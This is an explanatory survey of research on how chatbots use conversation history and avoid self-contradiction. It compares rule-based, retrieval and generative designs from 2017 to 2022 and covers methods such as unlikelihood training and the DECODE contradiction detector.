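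Of the three models, one receives 512 extra tokens of earlier text in damaged form, one receives the same tokens intact, and one receives no extra text. A value of 0 means the damage removed none of the information the model could use, and 1 means it removed all of it.

Shuffling all the words in the extra text removed 41% of its value for predicting the next 256 tokens, and 84% for the 256 after those. So these transformers used word order in distant text, unlike Khandelwal's LSTMs. Much of the useful order was local, since shuffling only within groups of three words removed 14% and 41%. Deleting everything except nouns removed just 20% of the text's value for the nearer tokens. Predictions worsened much more when O'Connor and Andreas deleted words only at test time, as in the earlier studies.

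Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding*, also retrained models on dialogues with shuffled utterances. The largest model had about 70 million parameters. The shuffling had little effect on perplexity, or on how well a simple classifier could extract information such as topic and intent from the models' internal states. This supports Sankar's conclusion that dialogue models of that time learned little from the order of turns.

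### Later and larger models

Sankar's networks had only two layers, because a transformer of the usual size overfitted the small datasets. Pretraining on other text removed that limit. He, Liu and Cho (2019), in *Analyzing the Forgetting Problem in Pretrain-Finetuning of Open-domain Dialogue Response Models*, used a transformer with six layers each in its encoder and decoder. Shuffling the words of the history in DailyDialog raised its perplexity by 12% when they trained it only on dialogue, and by 41% when they first trained it on 2.7 billion words of news. The rise for Sankar's transformer was 0.5%. The pretrained model also predicted replies much better, with a perplexity of 11.5 instead of 24.8, so in this case greater sensitivity accompanied better use of the history.

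Sensitivity was a less reliable guide to consistency. He and colleagues tried two ways of preserving what the model had learned from news, and had people hold eight-turn conversations with each version:

| Training on dialogue | Rise in perplexity from shuffled words | Users' rating for consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41% | 4.28 |
| Parameters kept close to their earlier values | 26% | 4.60 |
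| News mixed into the dialogue data | 60% | 4.75 |

The most sensitive version was the most consistent, but the least sensitive one came second.

Zhou, Li and Li (2021), in *Learning from Perturbations*, turned the test into a training method by rewarding a model for replies that became much less probable when the history was damaged. After this training, damaging the history raised perplexity on DailyDialog by an average of 3.69, up from 2.71, though results varied by more than that increase from one training run to another. A model trained this way should score higher on the test, so the higher score alone is weak evidence that it has become more coherent.

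For current chatbots, researchers can judge the replies instead of relying on perplexity. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), Huang, Choshen and colleagues gave four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, shortened histories from real conversations with chatbots. GPT-5 then compared the resulting replies with those based on the full history. Deleting the whole history made replies substantially worse, so these models clearly use it. Keeping only the last exchange between user and chatbot was often as good as keeping everything, and replacing the chatbot's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries was often better. The benefit of summaries fits the finding in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) that a model's own past replies can lower its success on a later task.

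Huang and colleagues found that 36.4% of the users' later messages needed no history, which helps explain why short histories worked so well. An average score over all messages can hide failures on the ones that depend on distant turns. In the dinner conversation, the request for a shopping list comes just after an exchange about the user's nerves, so a model given only that exchange would have no record of the menu.

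## Generative, retrieval and rule-based chatbots compared, 2017 to 2020

If a user discusses a menu with a neural chatbot and later asks for a shopping list, whether the chatbot still uses the menu depends on its learned parameters. Developers of rule-based chatbots decide in advance what the system stores, while retrieval chatbots reuse sentences from other conversations. Both types were still competing with generative chatbots in live tests between 2017 and 2020, and several of the best-known systems combined these designs.

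### Rules and stored facts

A rule can produce a fitting reply without any memory of the conversation. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes a copy of ELIZA with a template that turns "I am ..." into "Did you come to me because you are ..." If a user writes "I am worried about my nephew", the program matches the first two words, copies the rest, changes "my" to "your" and asks, "Did you come to me because you are worried about your nephew?" If she then writes "What should I cook for him?", the program uses a template for messages that begin with "What" and replies, "Why do you ask?" These templates rarely cause contradictions, because they ask questions instead of making claims, but they use only the user's latest message.

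ChatScript, a language for writing chatbots released in 2011, adds a memory. Each rule has a pattern and an output, and the output can store a value that lasts until another rule deletes it. An author could write one rule that records a nut allergy when a user mentions one, and another that checks this record before suggesting a dessert. Some rules apply only to the user's answer to a question the chatbot has just asked. ChatScript also marks each rule it has used, so that the chatbot doesn't repeat itself. These features work only for messages the author expected. If the user wrote that her nephew "can't go near almonds" and no pattern covered that phrase, the chatbot would store nothing.

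Chatbots that carry out tasks usually have a dialogue manager, a component that keeps track of the conversation and decides what to do next. Suppose a flight-booking program has slots for the origin, destination, date and time of day. A user writes, "I need to get to Lisbon on 3 May." The manager fills two slots, finds the origin empty and asks where the user is flying from. The user answers "Leeds", which could be either end of a journey, but the manager has stored its own last question and so treats Leeds as the origin. It then asks about the time of day, and the user replies, "Morning, but make it the 4th." The slots change as follows:

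| | Origin | Destination | Date | Time of day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first message | empty | Lisbon | 3 May | empty |
| After the second | Leeds | Lisbon | 3 May | empty |
| After the third | Leeds | Lisbon | 4 May | morning |

The program will still have Lisbon as the destination after two hundred more turns, because only a rule can change a slot. The new date replaced the old one, so the program cannot use the old one by mistake.

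Mistakes last just as long, so if a speech recogniser transcribes "Lisbon" as "Lisburn", every later reply will be consistent with the error. Dialogue managers therefore often repeat the details they have recorded or ask the user to confirm them. The program immediately loses any fact that the form has no slot for, such as a nephew's need for a nut-free meal. Bad rules can also make a program ignore what the user has already said. If it asks for each item in a fixed order, it will ask for the departure city even after the user has named it.

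### How retrieval chooses a sentence

A simple retrieval chatbot, like Cleverbot, returns the stored reply to whichever message is most similar to the user's. To compare messages, it can use TF-IDF (term frequency-inverse document frequency), which gives rare words more weight than common ones. If word $w$ occurs $c_w$ times in a message, and $n_w$ of the $N$ stored messages contain it, its weight is

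$$v_w=c_w\ln\frac{N}{n_w}.$$

The similarity of two messages $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_w u_wv_w}{\sqrt{\sum_w u_w^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_w v_w^2}}.$$

It is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if the messages share no weighted words.

This example uses an invented collection of three messages and ignores the words "do", "you", "have" and "any". "Like" occurs in two of the three messages, so its weight is ln 1.5, or 0.41. Every other word occurs in only one, so its weight is ln 3, or 1.10. The last two columns give each stored message's similarity to a new question.

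| Stored message | Stored reply | "Do you like walks?" | "Do you have any pets?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you like country walks?" | "Yes, I take my dog out every morning." | 0.73 | 0 |
| "Do you have pets?" | "No, I'm allergic to fur." | 0 | 1 |
| "Do you like films?" | "Mostly old westerns." | 0.12 | 0 |

If a user asks both questions, the chatbot says that it walks its dog every morning and then that it has no pets. Each reply is fluent and answers its question, but a dog owner wrote the first and a person with an allergy wrote the second. Adding the first question to the second search changes the scores to 0.53, 0.68 and 0.09, but the chatbot still picks the reply about fur.

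A dual encoder learns how to compare messages and replies instead of counting shared words. One network turns the conversation history into a list of numbers $c$, another turns a candidate reply into a list $r$, and the score is $c^{\top}Mr$, where $M$ is a learned table of numbers. Training raises the scores of real replies and lowers those of replies taken from other conversations. A question about pets can then match a reply about a spaniel even if they share no words. The program can compute $r$ for every stored reply in advance, which makes the search fast, but it has to compress the history into $c$ before it compares it with any candidate.

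A cross-encoder reads the history and a candidate together. It is usually more accurate but too slow for a large collection, because it must process the history again for every candidate. Humeau, Shuster and colleagues (2019), in *Poly-encoders*, proposed a compromise that was faster than a cross-encoder and more accurate than a dual encoder. A poly-encoder summarises the history as several lists $y_1,\ldots,y_m$, and each candidate $r$ uses attention to combine them:

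$$a_i=\frac{e^{r\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{r\cdot y_j}},\qquad \text{score}(r)=r\cdot\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_iy_i.$$

A candidate about dogs can therefore draw on different parts of the history from a candidate about films.

In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) used poly-encoders with 64 such lists. The larger one, with 622 million parameters, picked the real reply from 100 candidates 93% of the time in conversations about Wikipedia topics and 70% in conversations about emotional situations. The 99 wrong candidates were random, so most were probably off topic. A network could do well on this test, and in training on similar examples, without learning to notice when a reply on the right topic contradicts an earlier one.

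Human ratings give some support to the idea that retrieval chatbots are more interesting but less consistent than generative ones. In *Retrieve and Refine*, Weston, Dinan and Miller (2018) had people hold 100 short conversations with each of several chatbots and rate them out of 5. A retrieval chatbot scored 3.66 for engagingness, compared with 2.70 for an LSTM that generated its replies. The LSTM scored higher for consistency, at 3.90 compared with 3.61, but individual ratings varied so much that this difference could be due to chance.

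### The Alexa Prize

Amazon announced a university contest, the Alexa Prize, in 2016. *Conversational AI* (2018) describes the contest's goal as building a chatbot that could hold a coherent and engaging conversation for 20 minutes. Anyone in the United States with an Alexa device could talk to the entries and rate them afterwards.

MILABOT, a Montreal group's 2017 entry, had 22 components that proposed replies. They included the copy of ELIZA, a larger set of templates called Alice, a question-answering service, two dual encoders and a recurrent network that wrote follow-up questions word by word. Six components used VHRED, which had beaten a TF-IDF chatbot in the 2016 Twitter study, but only to help rank sentences that people had written. Fixed answers about the chatbot's name, age and location took priority over all other replies, which kept at least those facts constant. For other messages,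 a learned selector chose among the proposed replies.

The selector computed 1,458 features of the history and each candidate, such as shared words and the component that proposed it. Serban and colleagues first trained a network on almost 200,000 human ratings of single replies. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program to collect as much reward as possible over time. In the most successful version, the network estimated for each candidate the total

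$$R=\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the predicted rating of the reply $t$ steps ahead, rescaled so that an acceptable reply earns zero, and the system chose the candidate with the highest estimate. The researchers tried values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for $\gamma$. Even at 0.5, a reply five steps ahead counts for only 3% as much as the current one, so the selector had little reason to avoid a claim that would cause trouble much later. It learned from simulated conversations that tracked the type and mood of the user's messages but not their topic.

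In the first live test, about 200 users rated each of six selectors from 1 to 5. The reinforcement-learning version averaged 3.15. A simple rule, which used the question-answering service when it had an answer and Alice otherwise, averaged 2.86, and the other four learned selectors scored between 2.74 and 2.86. All teams in the semi-finals averaged 2.92, and the finalists averaged 3.31. In two later tests, the reinforcement-learning version scored 2.92 and 3.06, about the same as another learned selector that had scored 2.86 in the first test. Those tests did not include the simple rule, so the evidence that the reinforcement-learning version outperformed it comes from one experiment.

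The winning selector also chose more specific replies, averaging 1.98 noun phrases compared with 1.05 for the simple rule. Its replies shared more words with the user's messages, which Serban and colleagues took as a sign that it stayed on topic. None of its features checked a candidate against the chatbot's earlier claims, although the candidates came from Reddit users, newspaper readers and film characters, among others.

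Gunrock, which won in 2018, relied much more on rules. *Gunrock* (Yu, Cohn and colleagues, 2019) describes a dialogue manager that sends each message to one of 11 modules, most of them for a topic such as films or animals. Inside a module, hand-written rules move the conversation from one state to the next and pick a template for the reply. If a user gives a pet's name, the animal module can use it again later.

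The team also wrote more than 1,000 answers to questions about Gunrock itself, all for one outgoing character with an interest in science. When asked whether it liked the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Gunrock said it did, especially when the computer Watson competed. When asked why, it said it was impressed by what a supercomputer could do. A database like this keeps a chatbot from contradicting itself about its job, as a network trained on films does, but only for questions its writers anticipated.

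In early 2019, users rated Gunrock an average of 3.65 out of 5 over 34,432 conversations. Those who asked more about its backstory gave higher ratings, though they may have liked it more to begin with. The average conversation lasted 7.33 minutes, but half ended within 2.87 minutes. In the 2018 final, according to *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020), Gunrock's average score was 3.1 and its conversations averaged 9 minutes 59 seconds, half the contest's goal for length. Its ratings are not comparable with MILABOT's, because the users, the year and the state of the competition differed. The team's next version, *Gunrock 2.0* (2020), added generated acknowledgements and follow-up questions to the managed conversation.

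### XiaoIce and ConvAI2

Microsoft's XiaoIce, launched in China in 2014, was a hybrid on a much larger scale. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports more than 660 million users. A dialogue manager tracks the state of the conversation and sends each message to general chat or to one of more than 200 skills, such as recommending a song or booking a ticket. One conversation in the paper moves from a user's nerves about a singing contest to XiaoIce's favourite singer, then to one of his songs, and then to tickets for his next concert.

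XiaoIce averaged 23 exchanges per session, where an exchange is a message and its reply. This measures how long people stayed, which may have little to do with coherence. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can lengthen a conversation. They averaged over months of use because they expected people to stop using a chatbot that gave such replies.

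*The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 competition that compared retrieval and generative chatbots on the same task. Each chatbot received a short description of a character, and online workers got to know it in conversations of four to six turns each. The workers then rated their enjoyment of the conversation from 1 to 4, with 100 evaluations per chatbot. Two generative transformers came first and second, with 3.11 and 2.68. The best retrieval entry scored 2.44, the same as the organisers' own retrieval chatbot, and people scored 3.48. The organisers were unsure whether generation was better in general, because nobody had entered a retrieval chatbot based on a transformer.

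Even the best entries often contradicted themselves within a few turns. One said "i work as a snowboard instructor" and then "i work for a food company". After a user said "i work on computers", another entry asked what the user did for a living, and the user answered, "I just told you silly". The automatic scores did not reflect such faults. The runner-up had won on every automatic score, including perplexity, but asked too many questions. It began a reply with a question word 107 times in 100 conversations, while people did so 12 times.

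### Meena against older chatbots

By 2020, a large generative model could beat the older designs without a complex framework around it. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, introduced Google's Meena, a transformer with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 40 billion words of social media conversations. It read up to seven earlier turns. People held about 100 conversations of 14 to 28 turns with most of the chatbots, and 300 or nearly 200 with the others. Judges marked each reply as sensible or not, and each sensible reply as specific or not. A contradiction counted as not sensible, and "I don't know" as not specific. The final score is the average of the two percentages:

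| Chatbot | Main design | Sensible | Specific | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | none | 97% | 75% | 86% |
| Meena, full version | generative, with filters | not stated | not stated | 79% |
| Meena, basic version | generative | not stated | not stated | 72% |
| Mitsuku | rule-based | 72% | 40% | 56% |
| Cleverbot | retrieval | 68% | 45% | 56% |
| DialoGPT | generative | 57% | 39% | 48% |
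| XiaoIce | hybrid | 45% | 17% | 31% |

DialoGPT's score shows that generation alone was not enough. The comparison was unfair to some of the older chatbots. Google's volunteers talked to a limited version of XiaoIce in Mandarin. They used shared accounts and could not reset it between conversations, which its developers said harmed its control of context. The public version of Mitsuku was not the one that had won the Loebner Prize, a contest for human-like chatbots, five times. However, greetings and goodbyes made up a good part of these conversations, and Mitsuku and Cleverbot handled those well, which may have raised their scores.

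The full version of Meena outperformed the basic one in large part because of a hand-written rule that discarded any candidate reply sharing a long sequence of words with an earlier turn. About a third of the basic version's conversations contained a repeated turn towards the end. In one, Meena answered question after question, including "are you lying to me?", by saying it would love to go to Japan. Adding the rule raised the average score from 74% to 79%.

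Across versions of Meena, perplexity explained 93% of the variation in the score, a much closer relation than the ConvAI2 results would suggest. But those versions had similar designs, were trained on the same data and chose their replies in the same way. Perplexity doesn't measure how a program chooses among probable replies, and the ConvAI2 teams used different methods for that choice.

### Retrieve and refine

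Weston and colleagues combined retrieval, which offers lively sentences, with generation, which can fit a sentence to its context. Their system retrieves a reply, appends it to the conversation history and has a generator write the final reply from both. The generator can copy the retrieved reply, change it or ignore it. At first it mostly ignored the retrieved reply, and when it changed only a word or two, it often spoiled the sentence. In one case it replaced "peak" with "glacier" in a sentence about trying to peek in on a jazz concert. They therefore removed the character description from the generator's input, which made it rely more on the retrieved reply, and had the system copy that reply exactly whenever more than 60% of the words matched.

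This version scored 3.80 for engagingness, slightly above the retrieval chatbot's 3.66, and 3.80 for consistency, between the scores of the retrieval and generative chatbots. In direct comparisons of single replies, excluding ties, judges preferred it to the retrieval chatbot 54.5% of the time and to the generative one 53.7% of the time. It was worst at staying recognisably in character. People could tell its assigned character from a random one 65% of the time, compared with 90% for the generative chatbot. This was probably because so many of this version's sentences came from someone else's conversation.

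Roller and colleagues, at Facebook, tried the same approach with transformers when they built BlenderBot. To stop the generator from ignoring the retrieved reply, they replaced it with the real one half the time during training. They compared pure retrieval, pure generation and the hybrid in two experiments. In the first, each model talked to itself. In the second, people talked to the models, and the generator and hybrid had to write at least 20 tokens per reply. Other people then read pairs of conversations and chose the speaker they would prefer for a long conversation:

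| Comparison | Models talking to themselves, no minimum length | People talking to models, minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval against generation | 67% to 33% | 29% to 71% |
| Retrieval against hybrid | 60% to 40% | 30% to 70% |
| Hybrid against generation | 60% to 40% | 56% to 44% |

Retrieval ranked first in the earlier experiment and last in the later one. The experiments differed in more than reply length, but when Roller and colleagues removed the minimum reply length and collected new conversations with people, the hybrid again clearly beat the generator. With the minimum, the hybrid's lead was not statistically significant. Retrieval's earlier advantage seems to have come largely from the generator's short, dull replies. *Distilling the Knowledge of Large-scale Generative Models into Retrieval Models* (2021) instead used the largest BlenderBot generator to train a retrieval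 chatbot.

Judges preferred a purely generative BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters to Meena in 75% of comparisons, and a hybrid of similar size to Meena in 70%. A larger generative version, with 9.4 billion parameters, had better perplexity, but judges preferred the smaller generative version in 56% of comparisons.

Roller and colleagues asked the judges to imagine a long conversation, but showed them conversations of about 14 turns. BlenderBot could take in only 128 tokens of history. The researchers wrote that their tests were too short to expose its repetition and poor memory, and that it occasionally contradicted itself.

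None of the three designs disappeared when LLMs took over the writing of replies:

| | Rule-based | Retrieval | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it remembers | Facts that have a slot or variable, until a rule changes them | Nothing by itself, though the search may use recent turns | Whatever fits in its input, such as seven turns for Meena |
| What breaks first | Messages the author did not expect | Agreement between sentences by different people | Agreement with its own earlier replies |
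| Coverage | Narrow | As wide as its collection, but unable to adapt a sentence | Almost any topic |
| Cost of authoring | High, with over 1,000 answers for Gunrock's character alone | Low if a collection of conversations exists | Little writing but expensive training, which took 30 days on 2,048 processor cores for Meena |
| Role in present assistants | Required fields for calling other programs, and filters on replies | Search for documents and past messages, which the model reads before replying | Writing the reply |

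## Self-contradiction in large pretrained chatbots, 2018 to 2022

By 2020, large transformer chatbots such as Meena and BlenderBot wrote fluent replies that usually suited the latest message. As garbled and generic replies became rarer, contradictions became easier to see. In *I like fish, especially dolphins*, Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) give the example of a chatbot that said, "I am a stay at home mom." When the user asked how many children it had, it answered that it had none yet but planned to get married soon.

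Each specific claim a chatbot makes has to agree with all its earlier ones. Ten claims form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so the opportunities for contradiction grow much faster than the conversation. Larger models still contradicted themselves. Nie and colleagues pointed out that the problem persisted even in the 9.4-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot.

### Written profiles and Dialogue NLI

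*Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) introduced Persona-Chat, a dataset that uses written profiles instead of the persona embeddings of 2016. Each speaker's profile is a few sentences, such as "I am a blonde girl with short hair." A model can read the profile along with the conversation history, so at least those facts are always in its input.

A model can contradict a fact even when that fact is in its input. *Will I Sound Like Me?* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2020) describes a test in which three profile-based models ranked 31 candidate replies to the same conversation. Ten candidates followed from the profile, ten were unrelated to it, ten contradicted it, and one was the real reply. The models were "highly insensitive" to contradictions.

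These candidates came from *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018), which treats consistency as a case of natural language inference (NLI). In NLI, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For the Dialogue NLI dataset, online workers labelled Persona-Chat sentences with triples of a subject, a relation and an object. The researchers then used the triples to determine which sentences agreed and which conflicted.

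The method assumes that every contradiction lies in a pair of sentences, either two utterances by the same speaker or an utterance and a line of the profile. But some contradictions involve three sentences. For example, a chatbot might say at different times that it has two brothers, that it has no sisters and that it is one of five children. These claims contradict each other only when all three are combined.

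### Unlikelihood training

Ordinary training shows a model only what people did say. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, also used Dialogue NLI to show it what a speaker should not say. For a history $x$ and a contradictory reply $y^-$, they added the loss

$$\mathcal L_{\text{UL}}=-\sum_t\log\big(1-p_\theta(y^-_t\mid x,\,y^-_{<t})\big)$$

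to the usual loss on good replies, $\mathcal L_{\text{MLE}}$, which is the negative log-probability of the real tokens:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{MLE}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{UL}}.$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A token of the contradictory reply adds 2.30 to the unlikelihood loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.1. The loss penalises every token of the contradictory reply, including harmless ones such as "I", so the model also needs the good replies to learn which words caused the contradiction.

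Li and colleagues started with a transformer trained on about 2.2 billion Reddit examples. They measured the perplexity it gave to different kinds of sentences, first after a single earlier sentence and then after a whole dialogue. Contradictory sentences should have high perplexity.

| Relation to what came before | One sentence: ordinary training | One sentence: with unlikelihood | Whole dialogue: ordinary training | Whole dialogue: with unlikelihood |
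|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts it | 12.5 | 248.9 | 35.9 | 63.5 |
| Neutral | 36.7 | 39.4 | 45.1 | 40.3 |
| Agrees, according to the triples | 17.5 | 26.6 | 23.3 | 21.5 |

After ordinary training, the model assigned higher probability to contradictions than to neutral sentences. Li and colleagues attributed this to the words that contradictions share with the earlier text. After "I do not like running though", the sentence "I love running" had a perplexity of 25.5, making it more probable than "I despise running", at 29.9. Unlikelihood training raised the first figure to 226.9 and lowered the second to 9.4. Perplexity on ordinary Persona-Chat dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

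The improvement was smaller when the model read a whole dialogue. Given a neutral and a contradictory continuation, it assigned the neutral one a higher probability 69.8% of the time, up from 36.8%. Li and colleagues did not count contradictions in replies the model generated.

Sato, Akama and colleagues (2022), in *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models*, later ran a narrow test of generated replies. They gave the version of BlenderBot with about 3 billion parameters a statement it had supposedly made, such as "Yeah I'm in North Carolina", and asked a yes-or-no question about it. The consistent answer was yes to some questions ("Are you in North Carolina?") and no to others ("Aren't you in South Carolina?"). For each question, they collected the ten highest-scoring candidate replies and used a trained classifier to judge whether each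 meant yes or no.

The reported figures imply that 71% of the original model's candidates were consistent when the right answer was yes, and 57% when it was no. With strong unlikelihood training, the shares rose to 88% and 91%. Further training without the unlikelihood penalty gave 41% and 76%, so the penalty itself made a large difference. Unlikelihood training therefore changed what a chatbot was likely to say, at least for questions that repeat a statement made just before.

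### DECODE

Nie and colleagues built the DECODE (dialogue contradiction detection) dataset to cover more than personal facts. They showed online workers the beginning of a dialogue between two people and asked them to continue it so that the last utterance contradicted something its speaker had said earlier. The workers also marked the earlier utterances involved in the contradiction. This produced 17,713 contradictory dialogues from four sources, including conversations about Wikipedia topics and emotional situations.

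Three other people checked some of the dialogues, and in about 65% of these, all three agreed that there was a contradiction. Only these 4,121 dialogues went into the development and test sets. The researchers added an equal number of dialogues without contradictions to each part of the dataset.

They then compared two ways of using RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, as a detector. One joins the whole history $u_0,\ldots,u_{n-1}$ into a single text and estimates the probability that the last utterance $u_n$ contradicts it:

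$$\hat y=f(\,[u_0,u_1,\ldots,u_{n-1}],\,u_n).$$

The other compares the last utterance with each earlier utterance by the same speaker. If $S$ is the set of those utterances, the result is the highest probability for any pair:

$$\hat y=\max_{u_i\in S} f(u_i,u_n).$$

The pairwise detector also identifies which earlier utterance conflicts with the new one. The table gives the accuracy of both after training on DECODE:

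| Test | Whole history at once | Pairs of utterances |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues written by people | 96.85% | 93.19% |
| Conversations between people and chatbots | 70.03% | 84.69% |
| Written dialogues with the contradicted turns removed | 34.4% | 78.4% |

On dialogues like those in its training data, the whole-history detector did slightly better. But when the researchers deleted the turns that the last utterance contradicted, it still reported a contradiction about two times in three, while the pairwise detector did so about one time in five. The whole-history detector must have relied partly on how people write when someone asks them to contradict themselves. The pairwise detector has to use the earlier statement, and this helped it with chatbots' replies, which it had not seen in training.

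The training data mattered too. The same pairwise detector reached only 75.26% on chatbot conversations when it learned from Dialogue NLI instead of DECODE.

Comparing only one speaker's utterances can miss contradictions, because an answer may make sense only with its question. *CDCONV* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a chatbot that answers "Dogs, cats" when a user asks which animals it likes, then says it dislikes cats. The two answers conflict only because of the user's first question, which the pairwise detector never receives.

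### Detecting rare contradictions

Half the conversations in the chatbot test ended in a contradiction, whereas most real replies are consistent. Nie and colleagues therefore also ran the detector on every chatbot utterance in those conversations. It found 74.28% of the contradictions, but its precision was 23.94%, meaning that about three in four of its warnings were false.

A detector can have high accuracy but low precision when what it detects is rare. Suppose that 43 of every 1,000 utterances are contradictions, and that the detector correctly classifies 85% of contradictions and 85% of other utterances. It will flag about 37 of the contradictions and 144 of the other 957 utterances, so only about 20% of its warnings will be right.

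The data contained 381 contradictions in 8,933 utterances, or 4.3%. This is not the normal rate for chatbots, because the researchers had told some of the workers to try to make the chatbots contradict themselves, and had assembled the conversations for a test set in which half had to end with a contradiction.

The detector was more useful for comparing chatbots. Across types of chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.81 with the rate of contradictions that people marked. Frequent false alarms matter less in such a comparison, as long as they affect all the chatbots about equally.

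### Reranking BlenderBot's replies

A detector can also help a chatbot choose its reply. Nie and colleagues had the BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters generate several candidates and then picked the one with the lowest contradiction score. They tried this with beam search and with top-$k$ sampling, which draws each token at random from the $k$ most probable, here 40. The table gives the percentage of replies that contradicted the history according to the detector and to human judges:

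| Method | Detector: before | Detector: after | People: before | People: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 38.1% | 22.7% | 38.3% | 32.0% |
| Top-$k$ sampling | 29.0% | 1.1% | 31.8% | 25.6% |

All these percentages are high because half the histories came from points where a chatbot had contradicted itself. With top-$k$ sampling, reranking removed nearly all the contradictions by the detector's count but only about a fifth of them by the judges' count.

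Choosing replies by a detector's score also selects for the detector's mistakes. Suppose a chatbot generates 20 candidates, of which 16 are contradictory, and the detector misses a quarter of the contradictory replies but never flags a consistent one. The detector will pass four consistent replies and four contradictory ones, so a reply chosen at random from those eight has a 50% chance of being contradictory. This is better than the original 80%, but the detector will measure the system's contradiction rate as 0%. Nie and colleagues warned that their detector's figures after reranking were too optimistic for this reason.

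Beam search often produced candidates that were slight rewordings of each other, so if one was contradictory, many of the rest were too. Sato and colleagues found that, for questions that called for a denial, 23% of BlenderBot's lists of ten candidates contained no consistent reply, so even a perfect detector could not have selected one. Nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold, reduced that share to 0.6%. However, more than half the candidates in the remaining lists were contradictory, so the chatbot depended more heavily on the detector. Unlikelihood training improved the candidates, but 6% of the lists still had no consistent reply.

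### What provokes contradictions

Chatbots are especially likely to contradict themselves when a user returns to something already said. Zheng and colleagues built CDConv, a dataset of 12,000 short Chinese conversations, by provoking two chatbots called EVA and PLATO. Each conversation has two messages from a user and two replies. A program wrote the second message in one of several ways, and people then checked whether the second reply contradicted the history:

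| The user's second message | EVA | PLATO |
|---|---|---|
| A short filler, such as "Emm" | 4% | 3% |
| A question about something the chatbot said | 31% | 17% |
| The first question in other words | 24% | 21% |
| The first question with a word replaced by its opposite | 32% | 16% |
| "Do you know ...?" about something the user said | 62% | 43% |

In one conversation, a chatbot said it had eaten breakfast. When the user asked again using a different word for "breakfast", it said it hadn't eaten yet. In another, a user remarked that chrysanthemums bloom in autumn, and the chatbot agreed that they were beautiful and called autumn its lucky season. When the user then asked whether it knew when they bloom, it said no.

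Fillers caused a different error, in which the chatbot replied as if it were the user. This happened in 14% of EVA's replies to fillers and 27% of PLATO's. One chatbot said it was in the third year of junior high school and asked about the user, who answered "Emm". The chatbot then wrote that it was older and in the third year of senior high, apparently answering its own question.

Chatbots can contradict themselves when someone asks for more detail, which is more common than asking the same question twice in a row. In *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024) examined 50 of the chatbot contradictions in DECODE and found that 25 were answers to follow-up questions. In one of the paper's own examples, a speaker has hurt a toe doing ballet. When the other person asks whether the speaker practises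 often, one model, replying as the speaker, says it has never done ballet.

To find follow-up questions automatically, they used a language model to compute

$$\frac{P(\text{question}\mid\text{history without the turns in between})}{P(\text{question}\mid\text{history without the earlier statement})}.$$

The ratio is high when the question depends on the earlier statement and not on the turns in between. Seven models answered 100 questions with high ratios and 100 chosen at random, and ten people judged each answer. When the statement was three utterances before the question, at least three of the ten judges saw a contradiction in 11.6% of answers to high-ratio questions and 4.4% of answers to random ones.

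Sato and colleagues then collected 10,503 contradictory replies from eight models and compared them with those people had written for DECODE. Seven of the models sometimes contradicted themselves within a single reply. For example, Opt-66B, a language model with 66 billion parameters, generated a reply claiming both that it had visited a place and that it had never visited the country the place was in. Such replies made up 8% to 24% of the contradictions in samples of 50 from each of these models, while a sample of 200 human-written contradictions contained none.

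A detector trained on DECODE's human-written examples was right 95.2% of the time on similar examples but only 54% to 65.5% of the time on the models' replies. One trained on replies from other models in the new collection scored 69% to 80%. The comparison put the DECODE detector at a disadvantage, because the researchers had used a detector of that kind to pick the most contradictory-looking of 100 candidate replies each time, so many of the consistent replies in the collection were ones such a detector was likely to mistake for contradictions. On Nie and colleagues' own chatbot conversations, a detector trained on all of DECODE scored 82.9%, compared with 78.7% for the new one.

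### Contradictions in ordinary conversations

Conversations designed to provoke errors can reveal a chatbot's weaknesses, but not how often it fails in ordinary use. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) had students hold 400 conversations with four chatbots on any topic they liked. One of the chatbots was BlenderBot with DECODE reranking. The conversations averaged 30 turns, about half of them the chatbot's. Trained workers then labelled every chatbot reply for specific faults.

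Finch and colleagues found consistency problems in all four chatbots, including the one with reranking. Across the four, about 5% of replies contained a self-contradiction, a contradiction of the user or a needless repetition. More replies conflicted with common sense (15% to 20%) or ignored what the user had just said (about 10%), but contradiction was among the faults most closely related to how users rated a conversation.

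Two workers independently labelled 1,634 of the replies. Finch, Paek and Choi (2023) report in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* that human judges marked 101 of these (6.2%) as self-contradictions and 151 (9.2%) as contradicting or misremembering the user. If each reply had an independent 6.2% chance of contradicting an earlier one, about 62% of conversations with 15 chatbot replies would contain at least one self-contradiction. But the chance probably rises as the chatbot makes more claims.

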